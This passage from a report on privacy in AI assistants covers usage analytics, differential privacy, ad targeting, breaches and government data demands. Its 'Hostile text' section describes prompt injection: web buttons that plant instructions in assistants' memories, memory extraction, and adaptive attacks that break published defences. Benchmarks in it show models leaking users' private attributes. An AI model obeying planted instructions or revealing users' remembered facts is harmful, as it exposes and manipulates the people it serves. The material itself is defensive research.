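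5. A further model rates the descriptions for privacy, and the software removes those with low ratings.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. In a pilot, teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations, receiving only the descriptions and totals, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone from the results. They could not, according to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), but they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

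A minimum group size has the same weakness that the census offices found in suppression. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium. The report withholds the last category, but readers can subtract to find that it contains one conversation. Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation.

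An attacker can also fill a group with fake users. Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public chats and 100 invented users with medical problems. The attacker knew each user's age, gender and one symptom, planted chats designed to join the user's group, and tried to read the user's illness from the group's published description. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named an illness for 17% of the users and was right every time. Guessing from the known facts alone was right for about 24% of those users. With Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not written for, the attacker named an illness for 65% of the users and was right 98% of the time.

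The final privacy check did not help. In a related test, the attack extracted illnesses from 163 group descriptions, and the checking model flagged none of them. It gave the top rating to more than half of them, with the explanation that age, gender and symptoms are common details.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it doesn't announce the period a study covers until afterwards and it draws a random sample from a very large number of conversations. The sampling is a better defence than the delayed announcement. If a study used one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, which is expensive but feasible. However many chats the attacker planted, though, the target's chat would still have only one chance in 1,000 of being in the sample. The attack also succeeded less often in larger samples, working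 for only 2% of targets among 100,000 chats with Claude models, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

So Clio probably protects someone who mentions an illness once, but if they mention it in 300 chats during the period, there is a 26% chance that at least one of those chats enters the sample. Anthropic relies on each study using a fresh sample from a different period, and says it would reconsider the risk if it supported research that follows users over time, as a study of memory would have to do.

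### Usage reports with a guarantee

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at every step where a single conversation could affect the report. It groups conversations around noisy centres and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a prepared list, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes a description of each group from its most frequent keywords. Because this second model doesn't see any conversations, it would never receive instructions that a user typed to make it reveal secrets.

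The cost in detail was high. The team compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio that added no noise.

| Total ε, approximately | Share of topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 5 | 8% |

At the stricter setting, an ε of 5, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even this protection was not strong, because one conversation could still make a result up to 148 times as likely. Language models asked to compare the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but when they scored each system separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

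Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. Rare ones are the most likely, since a small group is less likely to reach a noisy minimum. Their removal protects people with unusual needs from exposure, but it also keeps those needs out of the reports an operator uses to improve its product.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania with much weaker settings than those. With Claude models, 65% of the illnesses the attacker extracted were correct at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25, compared with 100% for Clio. With Qwen models, 100% were still correct at ε = 50. A mathematical guarantee with a large ε can therefore fail to protect users, just as an informal filter can.

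A very large service can use a much smaller ε and still get useful results. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. If someone had a 10% suspicion about one conversation, the report could raise it to at most 10.4%. The study still produced about 800 groups, including requests to turn photos into oil paintings and requests for pictures of people in Brazil jerseys. The noise was too large to compare the length and wording of prompts precisely.

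Random sampling makes such a low figure easier to reach, because a conversation outside the sample can't affect the results. For example, running a method with ε = 1 on a random 1% of conversations gives every conversation an ε of about 0.017, provided nobody learns which ones were chosen.

Better design can also recover some of the lost detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions that analysts want answered. Its software finds categories that are common enough to pass a noisy threshold, and a model suggests rarer ones from general knowledge. The software then produces an artificial table that roughly preserves how the categories occur together. On public chats, using this table to answer questions with definite answers was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method. SHIP still performed poorly on questions about long sequences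 of changing topics, the kind a company might ask about years of memory.

### Product measurement, advertising and training

Operators also need everyday measurements, such as how often a feature fails. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google has used for this. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service in a secure enclave releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in enclaves. A model sorts each upload into a category, such as the topic of a voice recording, and the system adds noise to the category totals. Google's analysts see only the noisy totals, and outsiders can inspect the approved programs. The system doesn't yet hide clues such as the length of the encrypted data or the timing of the processing.

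Cheu and colleagues also show how a harmless-looking setting can leak data. Their software limits how many categories each upload can affect. To choose the limit, it ranks uploads from fewest categories to most and uses the number of categories in the 83rd of every 100. Suppose Alice's upload falls under "normal" and perhaps also under "embarrassing", and an attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads in one category and 17 in two. The limit will then be two if Alice's upload is in both categories and one otherwise. Without noise, the limit would reveal whether her upload falls under "embarrassing", so the software adds noise when choosing it.

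The same trick works against advertising statistics that rely on minimum group sizes. Suppose a company lets advertisers upload a list of at least 1,000 customers and tells them how many seem to fast during Ramadan. An advertiser could upload 999 accounts of its own that show no sign of fasting, and add Mira's. The count would be 0 or 1, depending on whether Mira seems to fast. Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 would change the count by 10 on average and hide her contribution. The same noise would barely affect a report that 2,000 people had bought something after seeing an advertisement, since an error of 10 is 0.5% of that total.

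Adding noise to the report does not protect users if clicking on the advertisement reveals the attribute. When a company shows an advertisement only to people who seem to fast and Mira clicks on it, the advertiser can infer that she is one of them.

A developer can also learn from all users by training a model on their chats. At each training step, the software can calculate how each user's chats would change the model, shrink any change above a fixed limit, add the changes together and add noise before applying the result. This keeps any one user from having much influence on the finished model, so an attacker can extract little about any of them. Joint differential privacy still holds if Mira's own memory enters her context window without noise, which gives her accurate answers. The main drawback is that the trained model is less accurate, and Annamalai and colleagues note that accuracy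 often drops most for unusual people and under-represented groups.

### One conversation or one person

A privacy guarantee can protect one message, one conversation or everything a person has ever written. The difference hardly matters for someone who uses an assistant twice, but it matters for a daily user because the privacy losses from separate conversations can add up. The table shows how they can add up at ε = 0.04 per conversation, the limit in Tucker-Ray and colleagues' study.

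| Conversations by one user | ε for all of them together | Largest change in the probability of a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 times |
| 25 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 4 | 55 times |
| 300 | 12 | 163,000 times |

These are worst cases, and conversations about unrelated subjects will usually reveal much less. But persistent memory makes the worst case more likely. An assistant that adds "vegetarian" to the context of every new chat can spread that one fact across hundreds of conversations, while the guarantee protects each conversation as if it were a separate secret.

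To protect all of a person's records together, the software has to limit their combined influence. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a system, DP-SPIN, that does this. Each record can add at most one point, divided among a fixed list of concepts, and the software scales down the total of any user who exceeds a cap. If the cap is 5 points and Mira has 300 conversations worth one point each, each is scaled down to a sixtieth of a point. Adding Laplace noise with an average size of 5 then protects her with ε = 1, however many conversations she has.

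The cap gives heavy users less weight, so the results reflect people more than traffic. This may suit an operator that wants to know how many users need a feature, but it gives a poor estimate of how much computing the feature will use. Razeghi tested protection for whole users on Amazon and Yelp reviews, so its accuracy on years of chats is still unknown.

| System | Main protection | What the mathematical limit covers |
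|---|---|---|
| Clio | Filters and minimum group sizes | No mathematical limit |
| OpenAI's usage research | Fixed categories and a minimum of 100 users | No mathematical limit |
| Urania | Noise in groups and keyword counts | One conversation |
| SHIP | Noise in categories and an artificial table | One record, such as a conversation |
| Google's enclave system | Noise added inside enclaves | One upload from a device |
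| DP-SPIN | Noise in totals for fixed concepts | One record or one user |

Even a limit that covers a whole user applies only to the reports included in the calculation. An operator that publishes a monthly report with ε = 0.1 per user reaches a total of 6 after five years. More precise accounting lowers this to about 4.7, with at most a one in a million chance that the limit fails. Google plans to let its analysts set a limit per user per week. If ε were 1 each week, the weekly limits would add up to 52 over a year.

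Readers can remove much of the noise by averaging repeated reports. If the same three users have a rare illness throughout those five years, each monthly count will be off by 10 on average, but the average of all 60 will usually be within 2 of the truth. An operator should therefore limit each user's total privacy loss over many years and divide that limit among the reports it expects to publish. Publishing less often is the easiest way to make the statistics more accurate. With a limit of 1 for five years, each count would be off by 60 on average in monthly reports and by 5 in yearly ones.

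### Randomised response over a year

A user's device can add noise to an answer before sending it to the operator. Abowd and colleagues cite randomised response, a method from 1965, as an early example of adding noise during collection. Mira's phone could use this method to answer a yes-or-no question with two coin tosses. If the first toss is heads, the phone sends the true answer. If it is tails, the phone sends "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. The answer is then true 75% of the time, and ε is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

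Suppose 1% of users have a trait. Of a million users, 7,500 with the trait and 247,500 without it will answer "yes". A user who does so therefore has the trait with a probability of

7,500 / (7,500 + 247,500) = 2.9%

One answer tells the operator very little about Mira. The total is still useful, because the operator can work backwards from the share of "yes" answers:

estimated share = (share answering "yes" − 0.25) / 0.5

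With 25.5% answering "yes", the estimate is 1%. If 10,000 people have the trait, chance would typically put the estimate off by about 900. If the operator instead collected true answers and added Laplace noise with the same ε, the error would be about one person. Not having to trust the operator therefore means accepting a much larger error, which makes the method useless for small groups. With only 10,000 users, 100 of whom have the trait, the typical error would be nearly 90 people.

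The protection doesn't last if the phone tosses new coins every month. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone with the trait as from someone without it, and a "no" is a third as likely. Suppose Mira's phone sends nine "yes" answers and three "no" answers in a year:

1. Before the first answer, the odds that she has the trait are 1 to 99.
2. The nine "yes" answers multiply the odds by 3⁹, and the three "no" answers divide them by 3³.
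3. The result is 3⁶, or 729, to 99, which is a probability of 88%.

Nine is also the expected number of "yes" answers from someone who has the trait. If the operator searched a million users for those with nine or more, it would find about 6,900 people, 94% of whom would have the trait. Twelve harmless-looking surveys would have let the operator search for users by attribute, even though each user could plausibly deny every answer their phone sent.

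### Sending the same noisy answer every time

The remedy is for the phone to toss the coins once, store the noisy answer, and send it again whenever the operator asks the same question. Twelve copies of "yes" reveal no more than one, so the probability stays at 2.9% however many years the operator keeps asking.

Reusing each user's noisy answer makes totals averaged over several months less accurate. If users gave fresh answers each month, the operator could average a year's results and reduce its typical error from about 900 people to 250. The error stays at about 900 when answers are fixed, because the same users give the same wrong answers every month.

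A trait that changes is harder to handle. If the phone keeps its first answer forever, the operator can't follow trends. The phone could instead store one noisy answer for when the trait is present and another for when it is absent. But the two answers differ 62.5% of the time, and in those cases the operator would see the answer switch when the trait changed. If the question is whether Mira currently wants breakfast before dawn, her answer could switch at the start of Ramadan and back at the end, then do the same about eleven days earlier the next year. The dates would reveal the fast even though each answer was noisy.

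Fixed answers can also identify a device. Thirty of them have about a billion possible combinations, so someone could use them to recognise Mira's phone after she opened a new account. Her phone could prevent an exact match by adding fresh noise to each fixed answer before sending it. Someone who averaged many reports could then learn the fixed answer, but not the true one. If the fresh noise reversed a quarter of the answers, the typical error in one month's total would roughly double.

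When Mira replaces her phone, the stored answers must move to the new one, because a new set of coin tosses would give the operator more evidence. The operator can also get more evidence by asking different questions about the same trait. Noisy answers about early breakfasts, Friday shifts and Ramadan recipes all bear on Mira's religion, and the operator can combine them even if the phone never changes any of them. The software therefore needs a limit on the total ε of all the questions it will ever answer about her, and must refuse further questions once it reaches that limit.

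## Limiting use by the operator and theft by outsiders

Adding noise to the operator's statistics protects Mira's data in them, but it doesn't stop the operator from using her profile directly. If the operator holds the keys, the main limit on that use is its own terms, which it can change.

### What the terms allow at the end of 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the two cheapest plans, Free and Go, may see them. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use past chats and memory to choose an ad if the user's ad settings permit it. With personalisation off, it uses the current chat and basic context such as general location. Advertisers receive total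 views and clicks, but no chats or memories.

OpenAI doesn't place ads next to conversations about health or politics, but an ad beneath a recipe can still draw on other chats. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says the company doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. That may not protect Mira, because her request for early breakfasts doesn't look sensitive.

European users have more say over how their chats are used for ads. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's EU policy requires consent for ads that draw on earlier chats. Ads based on the current chat don't require consent, because OpenAI relies on "legitimate interest" as the legal ground for them.

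Meta has gone further with its general assistant, Meta AI. Since 16 December 2025, the company has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see (Meta, 2025). Someone who chats about hiking may get ads for boots. MacRumors (2025) found no way to opt out, although users can limit some ad topics and block individual advertisers. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for ads. According to Naidu (2025), the revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

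Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can read a user's email, fill in forms and make purchases. Meta (2026) promises not to share Muse conversations with its ad systems, and expects to earn a small fee from transactions instead.

| | ChatGPT (Free and Go) | Meta AI | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations can influence ads | Yes, depending on settings | Yes, with no opt-out at launch | No |
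| Conversations can train models | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes | Yes, unless the user opts out |

Muse's profiles are extensive even though the data is kept from advertisers. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions and found that every hour it updates its files on users and the people they mention. The files cover disputes, alliances and goals that the user has "not said out loud". The instructions give the example of a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. Muse agents also send Meta lessons about what works, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta did not dispute these findings but pointed out that users can read and export the files, which is more openness than most assistants offer.

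*Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) notes that some of Muse's privacy protections don't apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram. A user who reads about Muse's protections could easily assume that they all apply there too. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep ads out of Claude.

Staff may read conversations too. OpenAI's policy permits it to monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse, and to give personal data to contractors, including those who handle support and safety. In August 2026 the company introduced Private Safety Processing, which aims to detect misuse while exposing less customer data, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). Meta's trained reviewers process voice recordings from Quest headsets if the user's settings allow it. Google warned Gemini users in 2025 that human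 reviewers read some chats, and that it could keep those chats for up to three years even if the user deleted them.

A company can also use terms like these to defend itself against lawsuits from its users. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy lawsuit because the plaintiff had accepted terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties".

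### The sale of 23andMe

23andMe, an American company that sold DNA tests by post, held genetic data on about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. In its privacy policy, the company made promises about that data but also reserved the right to transfer it in a bankruptcy or sale.

Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction for 23andMe with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. Meanwhile, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that 23andMe could not sell genetic data without each customer's consent. A judge approved the sale to the non-profit in June 2025. The buyer agreed to follow the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

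Customers could have done much worse, but they had no vote on who would own their data, and a $49 million difference between bids decided it. Deletion was the only protection they controlled, and about 1.9 million had requested it by June. Most of the others probably never considered it or had forgotten taking a test.

OpenAI's May 2026 policy similarly allows the company to transfer personal data to a successor "along with other assets" in a bankruptcy, reorganisation or other major transaction. OpenAI may also disclose the data to the other parties while they examine the deal, so a bidder could see some of it without buying the company. ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, lists a newer version from September.

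If an assistant were sold, its user profiles would keep growing under the new owner because people talk to an assistant every day, whereas 23andMe's customers took a DNA test once. The new owner could add a use for the profiles by changing the terms and waiting for users to click "accept".

### Controls on use, and whether a new owner could remove them

Compartments are separate stores for different parts of a user's life, such as work, health and family. The software opens only those that a request needs. ChatGPT's project-only memory is a simple version. Compartments limit what one mistake can expose and separate facts that are revealing in combination. Mira's breakfasts would go under food and her Friday middays under work, so a request that opened only one would not show the pattern. But the assistant needs both compartments when she asks for meals to fit her shifts.

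If the compartments are folders in a database the operator can read, a new owner can merge them with a single query. Encrypting each compartment with its own key, held on the user's device, means the owner must first change the software on that device.

A purpose label records what an entry is for. The software can enforce labels like this:

1. When it saves "Wants very early breakfasts", it adds the label "planning meals, for Mira only".
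2. When Mira asks for help with an email to her manager, the app marks the request "writing to employer". The language model has no say in this.
3. A separate program compares the two labels and withholds the breakfast entry.
4. The model writes the email using only the entries that passed.

Permission should be checked before an entry reaches the model, since a model can't reveal an entry it never received. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes this order for agents that deal with several audiences. The labels on the entries have to be right, though, and a model will probably write most of them.

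A new owner could quickly add "advertising" to every label. A stronger version would let only programs on a list approved by users' phones decrypt the data, as Google's system for private statistics does. A new owner would then need the phones to approve the advertising program, and outsiders could see that program on the list.

Staff access should require two people. An employee who wants to open Mira's profile gives a reason, someone from another team approves it, and access ends after an hour or so. The system logs the request, and each log record includes a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can remove a record without breaking the chain. An outside organisation keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint.

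Requiring approval for each profile makes reading one a small nuisance and reading all of them very slow. If each approval takes five minutes, a million profiles would take one approver about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. The rule must require approval per profile rather than per query, because otherwise two people could approve a single query that returns every profile.

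A new owner could appoint both of the people who must sign, or abolish the two-person rule. The director of the US Census Bureau in 1942 could easily have found a second person to sign. The log can't prevent this, but if copies of it are stored elsewhere, the owner can't hide what happened before the change.

Outside auditors can check whether the other controls work if they can inspect the running system as well as the documents. A company can normally end an audit contract at will, but a regulator's order is harder to escape. In 2019 Facebook agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that required independent privacy assessments for 20 years, and the order also binds the company's successors. Among controls that still let the operator read the data, such a legal duty is the most likely to survive a sale. But it depends on a regulator willing to enforce it, and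 regulators usually impose one only after something has gone wrong.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity offers a general way to decide what the labels should permit. It holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting where it was shared. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) contrasts this with sorting facts into public and private. Judging a flow means asking who is sending the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender shared it.

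Mira expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her blood test, but not her landlord, though the result is equally sensitive in both cases. An assistant should mention her employer's letter when it helps with a visa form and leave it out of a message to her book club. A filter that only labels the letter "sensitive" would either block it in both cases or allow it in both.

CIMemories, a test that Mireshghallah and colleagues published in November 2025, measures whether models can make this distinction. It gives a model the profile of an invented user with more than 100 attributes, then sets tasks such as applying for a loan or emailing a landlord. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that each pair of attribute and task has a label indicating whether sharing is inappropriate, as it would be for medical history in a loan application.

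The worst of the leading models inappropriately revealed 69% of attributes. GPT-5 leaked only 0.1% after one task, but after 40 tasks 9.6% had leaked at least once, and 25.1% had when the team ran every task five times. The model leaked different facts on different runs of the same prompt, so an operator that tests each task once will badly underestimate how much the assistant reveals about a daily user over a year. Telling models to respect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

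Training can reduce leaks considerably. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on CIMemories. After 48 tasks, the original model had leaked about 26% of attributes at least once, and a version trained with an earlier method had leaked about 21%. The paper's own method kept the figure below 5%. Commercial assistants use much stronger models, so the result mainly shows that a model can be trained to leak less.

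A model's judgement about what to share is also easy to untrain. *Privacy Collapse* found that further training can damage it even when the purpose is innocent. A model trained to be more helpful might learn to favour using memory and mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A new owner could undo the protection without meaning to. Operators should repeat the test after every update, and should not rely on the model's judgement where a label could withhold the entry.

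In *PiSAs* (2026), several users work on a task through AI agents. A run fails if an agent leaks an inappropriate fact, shows a fact to a user who shouldn't see it, or doesn't gather what the task requires. When a fact reached the wrong user, it was more often one the task needed, so labels in a shared assistant have to name the recipient as well as the purpose.

CIMemories stores its secrets as stated facts, so it would miss a user's religion if that could be inferred only from two years of breakfasts. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) addresses this problem by testing for risks that arise across separate sessions.

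These tests cover what an assistant tells other people, not how the operator itself uses the profile, although the same five questions apply. Mira mentioned her move to get help finding a flat. If the operator uses it to choose furniture ads, the recipient and the terms have both changed, even if no advertiser learns her name. Contextual integrity is about whether she expected that use, which is different from whether she accepted a contract allowing it. Defenders of such ads can still fairly argue that an adult who has read the settings page accepted the contract and gets a free assistant in return.

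### Stolen accounts and open databases

A theft from a few accounts can expose many people. In 2023 attackers got into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe by trying passwords that customers had reused from other websites. Through a feature that shows users their genetic relatives, they copied information about 6.9 million people. They then offered lists of people with Ashkenazi Jewish or Chinese ancestry for sale. In June 2025 the British data protection regulator fined the company £2.31 million.

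The attackers had in effect run an attribute search from outside. If an assistant keeps files on its users' friends and relatives, a breach of one account could similarly expose those people, although a thief would have to break into many more accounts to cover a population.

A second proof of identity at login, such as a code or a physical key, stops most attacks that use stolen passwords. In a 2023 study of Microsoft business accounts, Meyer and colleagues estimated that requiring one reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2% overall, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. A second proof at login doesn't help when someone picks up an unlocked phone, so an assistant should ask for it again before exporting a whole profile. It should perhaps also notify the user's other devices and wait a day before exporting, since someone moving to a rival assistant can usually wait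 that long.

Outsiders can sometimes steal data without an account. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it, but Wiz could not tell whether anyone else had found it first. An operator may forget logs like these when it decides how to protect its memory store.

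Encryption with keys held elsewhere is the most useful defence against such a mistake, and short retention limits the loss.

### Hostile text

A language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions planted in a web page, email or document it reads. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. An attacker can use it to make an assistant store false memories or reveal what it remembers, as happened when Gemini's memories leaked into test emails.

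Businesses already try to plant instructions in assistants' memories for profit. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that it had found more than 50 prompts of this kind from 31 companies over 60 days. The companies had put "Summarise with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If this worked, the assistant might recommend the company months later without the user knowing why.

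One defence is to save memories only from what the user types, not from web pages or attachments. This would have prevented much of the extra storage that Jarin and colleagues saw when they pasted text into Copilot and Claude. But it may fail against the buttons whose links put an instruction into the user's own message. The software needs to treat text that arrives through a link as untrusted and ask the user before saving anything from it. It should also record where each memory came from so that the operator can remove all those from a bad source at once.

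Chen and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded in extracting memories from memory systems up to 75% of the time. These results are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini. Jarin and colleagues point out that earlier studies used custom-built memory systems with weaker safeguards or none.

Measurements on commercial products are less alarming but still concerning. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a version of Claude that operates a web browser against 123 hostile test cases. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% with them. At the lower rate, six independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model on a different test.

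A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail against real attackers, who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

It is safer to design the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone and a second model reads outside text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any step that breaks a rule, such as sending a remembered fact to an address found in an email. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for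 the undefended system. That is a modest loss for protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack, although somebody still has to write good rules.

Muse has a similar but simpler safeguard. A separate agent, Sentinel, has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user when necessary. Meta's announcement gives no figures on how often Sentinel misses a leak. The approach also relies partly on users, who may approve requests without reading them if they get many in a day.

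### Connected tools

When a user connects a mailbox or calendar, the assistant's software receives a token, a long password that gives it access without asking the user again. Anyone who steals the token can also get into the account, without having to trick the model.

In August 2025 thieves stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat tool that companies use to talk to customers on their websites. According to Google's security researchers, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations, then searched it for passwords. Many of the victims were security companies or large technology firms, but their own defences made little difference because Salesforce treated the thieves as an application that the customer had approved.

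An operator can reduce this risk by requesting narrow tokens that expire quickly. A token that reads only calendar entries for the coming week can't expose ten years of email. The operator should also store tokens apart from the profiles, bind each one to the server that uses it so that a copy won't work elsewhere, and cancel any that have been idle for a month. These measures make some tasks slower, and a user may have to reconnect an app now and then.

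## Preparing for government demands

Unlike a thief, who has to get past an operator's security, a government can order the operator to hand over data. How much the operator discloses depends on the kind of demand, what data it has stored and whether it can read that data.

### What each demand can obtain

All five leading assistants come from American companies, so American law matters most. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 distinguishes the content of messages from other records, such as a customer's name. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and replies both count as content, so agencies need a warrant to get them. Federal investigators cited the act when they sought a warrant for data held by OpenAI in 2025, which suggests they agree. Memory entries and summaries record what users said in their chats,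 so courts will probably treat them as content too.

| Demand | What a US agency can get with it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Name, email address, payment details, times of use | Usually no judge |
| Court order for records | Further account records, but no chats | A judge, on weaker grounds than for a warrant |
| Search warrant | Chats and, very probably, memory | A judge, who must find probable cause |
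| Preservation request | Nothing yet, but the operator keeps a copy for 90 days, or 180 if the agency asks again | Nobody outside the agency |
| Emergency request | What the operator believes is necessary to prevent death or serious injury | The operator |
| National security letter | Limited information about a user's identity | Usually no judge |
| Order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Chats and account records | A special court that sits in secret |

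Even a subpoena could expose Mira's religious practice, because the times at which she opens her assistant during Ramadan suggest that she is fasting. A preservation request can also keep her history available after she deletes it. If the operator receives a request on Monday and she clears her history on Tuesday, the operator still has Monday's copy when the warrant comes.

Foreign police can ask the US government to obtain data for them under a treaty, but the process is slow. Countries that have a special agreement with the United States, such as Britain, can send orders directly to American companies. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on government requests that it may also answer other foreign orders directly if they are binding in the requesting country and consistent with US law and human rights norms.

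A separate Irish company provides ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Before disclosing user data, it requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law, even for details that American police could get with a subpoena. Agencies from elsewhere, including the United States, normally have to go through the Irish authorities. An EU regulation adopted in 2023 and due to apply from August 2026 lets a judge in one member state order data directly from a company in another.

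### How many demands AI companies receive

OpenAI's figures have risen quickly. The numbers for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and the others from its earlier reports.

| Requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total grew about elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests.

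Anthropic received no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half of the year, it received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It provided data for seven of 20 non-content requests and received seven preservation requests. Its transparency page listed no newer figures in July 2026.

These numbers are small for services of this size. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, received 5,347 subpoenas from US authorities in the second half of 2025. But demand can grow fast once investigators learn that a company has useful data. In 2016, Google received its first warrant for data on everyone who had been near a particular place. It received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

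The number of accounts involved is more informative than the number of requests, because a single attribute search could cover a million people. OpenAI's 62 content disclosures involved 84 accounts, so none of them can have been a mass search. Published figures on national security orders are much less useful. Anthropic reports them a year late and in bands, and its figure for 2024 is "0-99".

### Chats as evidence

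The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data came from an investigation of child sexual abuse websites. Pfefferkorn (2025) explains in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that an undercover agent was talking to a site administrator whose name the agency didn't know. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. Investigators gave this text to OpenAI and asked who had written the prompts, what else that person had discussed with ChatGPT, and how they had paid. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect. The case is *U.S. v. Hoehner*, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

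The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, the assistant made by xAI.

Investigators can sometimes get a user's conversations without going to the operator. When FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. He had used Claude to work out a defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. He argued that the documents were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps conversations with a lawyer out of court.

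Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, disagreed for three reasons. Claude isn't a lawyer. The conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. And Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, so he wasn't using it to get legal advice from them. Rakoff also refused to protect the documents as trial preparation, because neither the lawyers nor anyone acting for them had produced the documents.

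Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that the ruling is flawed and threatens access to legal help through AI. They ask whether a defendant who needs an AI translator would lose privilege too. A federal court in Michigan reached a different result for a self-represented litigant who used ChatGPT to prepare. Judge Rakoff left open whether the result in *Heppner* would change if a lawyer had directed the client to use AI, or if the company had a different privacy policy (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Users might therefore have a stronger claim to confidentiality if the operator can't read their chats, but no court has settled this.

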